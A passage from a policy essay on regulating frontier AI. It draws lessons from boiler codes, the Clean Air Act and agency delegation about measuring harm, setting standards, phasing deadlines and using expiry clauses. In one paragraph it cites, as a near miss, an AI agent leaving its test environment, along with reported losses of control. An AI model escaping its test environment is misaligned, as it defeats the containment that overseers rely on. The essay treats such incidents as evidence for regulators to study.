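Frontier AI falls furthest short on the condition that harm be measurable. If a new rule had cut boiler explosions from 350 a year to 175, the difference would have been obvious within a year or two. But if ten AI developers each had a 9.5% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, an appalling risk, there would still be about a 5% chance of three years passing without one. Three such years would therefore be weak evidence that a law was working, and nobody should want to wait for disasters to get better data.

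Boiler inspectors also gathered evidence from defects, mostly in boilers that had not exploded. In 1920 the Hartford company's inspectors carried out 393,900 internal inspections and found 23,063 defects they considered dangerous, about one for every 17 inspections. For AI, the closest equivalent is a near miss, such as an agent that leaves its test environment without doing lasting damage. The 80 or more losses of control in California's complaint against OpenAI would be enough to begin looking for patterns. But SB 53 covers few near misses, and a broader definition that included more of them would help standards bodies more than a longer framework would.

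Regulators also need a limit for whatever they measure. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that public authorities set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI. Engineers could then turn that rate into tests, as they did with aviation's one-in-a-billion standard. The paper finds that no major jurisdiction has set such a rate. The proposal suits systems that fail often enough to count the failures, but it would be hard to apply to a model that might help with one attack in a decade.

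The condition that someone be able to write the rules is partly met. CAISI, ISO and the testing institutes are at work and have better access to frontier models than they did in 2024. But ASME had decades of experience with machines that changed slowly, while CAISI's draft on uplift was less than two weeks old in early December 2026.

Room to revise is the easiest condition to meet. Developers can update their own frameworks, New York's office can write rules, and California will review its definitions every year. Wisconsin revised its boiler rules in the 1920s and the 1940s, but an AI rule left unchanged for that long would be useless. Bommasani and colleagues recommend letting officials replace a measure entirely, as well as change its value. For example, if computing power stopped being a good sign of danger, raising or lowering the threshold would not be enough.

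### Phased dates

Legislators can delay the duties that need more preparation, as Illinois did with its audit requirement. Companies and auditors then have time to get ready and know the deadline. NHTSA also phased in its airbag rule, letting carmakers rely on improved seat belts until full passive protection became compulsory.

A law's deadline could arrive before the technical standard is ready. The Clean Air Act addressed this risk by allowing a one-year suspension of its deadline, which carmakers had to justify with evidence. A state could do the same for AI audits by requiring a developer that wanted more time to show which part of the audit nobody could yet perform. A standards committee would need the same information.

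### Duties that tighten when a standard appears

A law can require disclosure first and add stricter rules once a good test exists. *Governing the Rule Space* suggests giving standards more legal force as the technology matures. They would start with shared vocabulary and measurement methods, and stricter requirements would follow as use and risk grow. Faveri and colleagues similarly recommend technical reports for new systems, and formal standards with certification for mature ones where the public interest is strong.

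Boiler laws used a simple version of this. A Maine Legislature bill, *An Act Revising Laws Relating to Boilers and Unfired Steam Pressure Vessels* (1957), required the state's board to make rules that followed ASME's code and its amendments "as nearly as practicable". The state could therefore keep up with changes to the code without passing a new law each time, and the board could reject changes that didn't make sense.

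For AI, someone must decide when a test is good enough to trigger the stricter duty. If a standards committee decides, developers whose experts sit on it could gain by delaying its work. To limit delay, the law could let a state agency choose an interim method if the committee misses a deadline.

### Delegation to an agency

When California's legislature decided in 1913 to regulate industrial safety, it passed broad statutes and left the details to a commission. Cook explains that writing all the details into law would have made the law inflexible. The commission set up committees of employers, workers, insurers and officials, held public hearings and copied most of the technical content from ASME.

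King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a similar case for the FRONTIER Act. He argues that technical criteria written into a statute today would soon have the wrong numbers or stop applying. Even regulating the model might become the wrong approach, he says, because much of the danger could come from how people customise and use it. He therefore likes that the bill would leave these judgements to IVOs, private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. This resembles the "regulatory markets" that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in 2023, in which government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them.

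King is right about the statute, since Congress would struggle to update a virology test every few months. But his proposal still needs the missing standard. He expects competition to reward good verifiers because developers will avoid slow or incompetent ones, though developers may also avoid strict ones. Commerce could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but it would need its own standard to recognise leniency. California's commission had ASME's code to copy, while Commerce would have mostly drafts.

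King seems aware of the problem, because he wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI so it can supply shared methods. The June draft of the bill would have authorised $100 million a year for this. He also suggests that the law could cover models that score highly on benchmarks chosen by Commerce, even if they used less computing power than the current threshold. An imperfect benchmark is more acceptable for this purpose than as a pass mark, because a mistaken score would lead to extra scrutiny rather than a ban.

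### Expiry clauses

An expiry clause ends a law, or part of it, on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This is the most direct answer to the worry that early rules will make bad methods permanent. It also forces legislators to review the evidence again.

But opponents of a law can then defeat it by doing nothing. Under the Clean Air Act, by contrast, the limits stayed in force unless Congress changed them. In 1976 carmakers supported a filibuster that blocked a set of amendments, including a further extension of their own deadline. That left them facing the old limits and having to shut down production lines. They needed a new law, so they had a reason to compromise. If the limits had expired instead, the same filibuster would have freed the companies from them.

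Legislators could avoid this by putting the expiry date on the technical details and keeping the basic duty permanent. For example, a state could require every large developer to publish its uplift tests from 2028, using any method it can justify. A year after CAISI published a final method, developers would have to use it or explain why another was better. If CAISI had not published one by 2030, a state agency would choose an interim method, which would expire after two years unless renewed. Developers would then go back to publishing and justifying their own tests. These rules would not define what result was safe enough for release.
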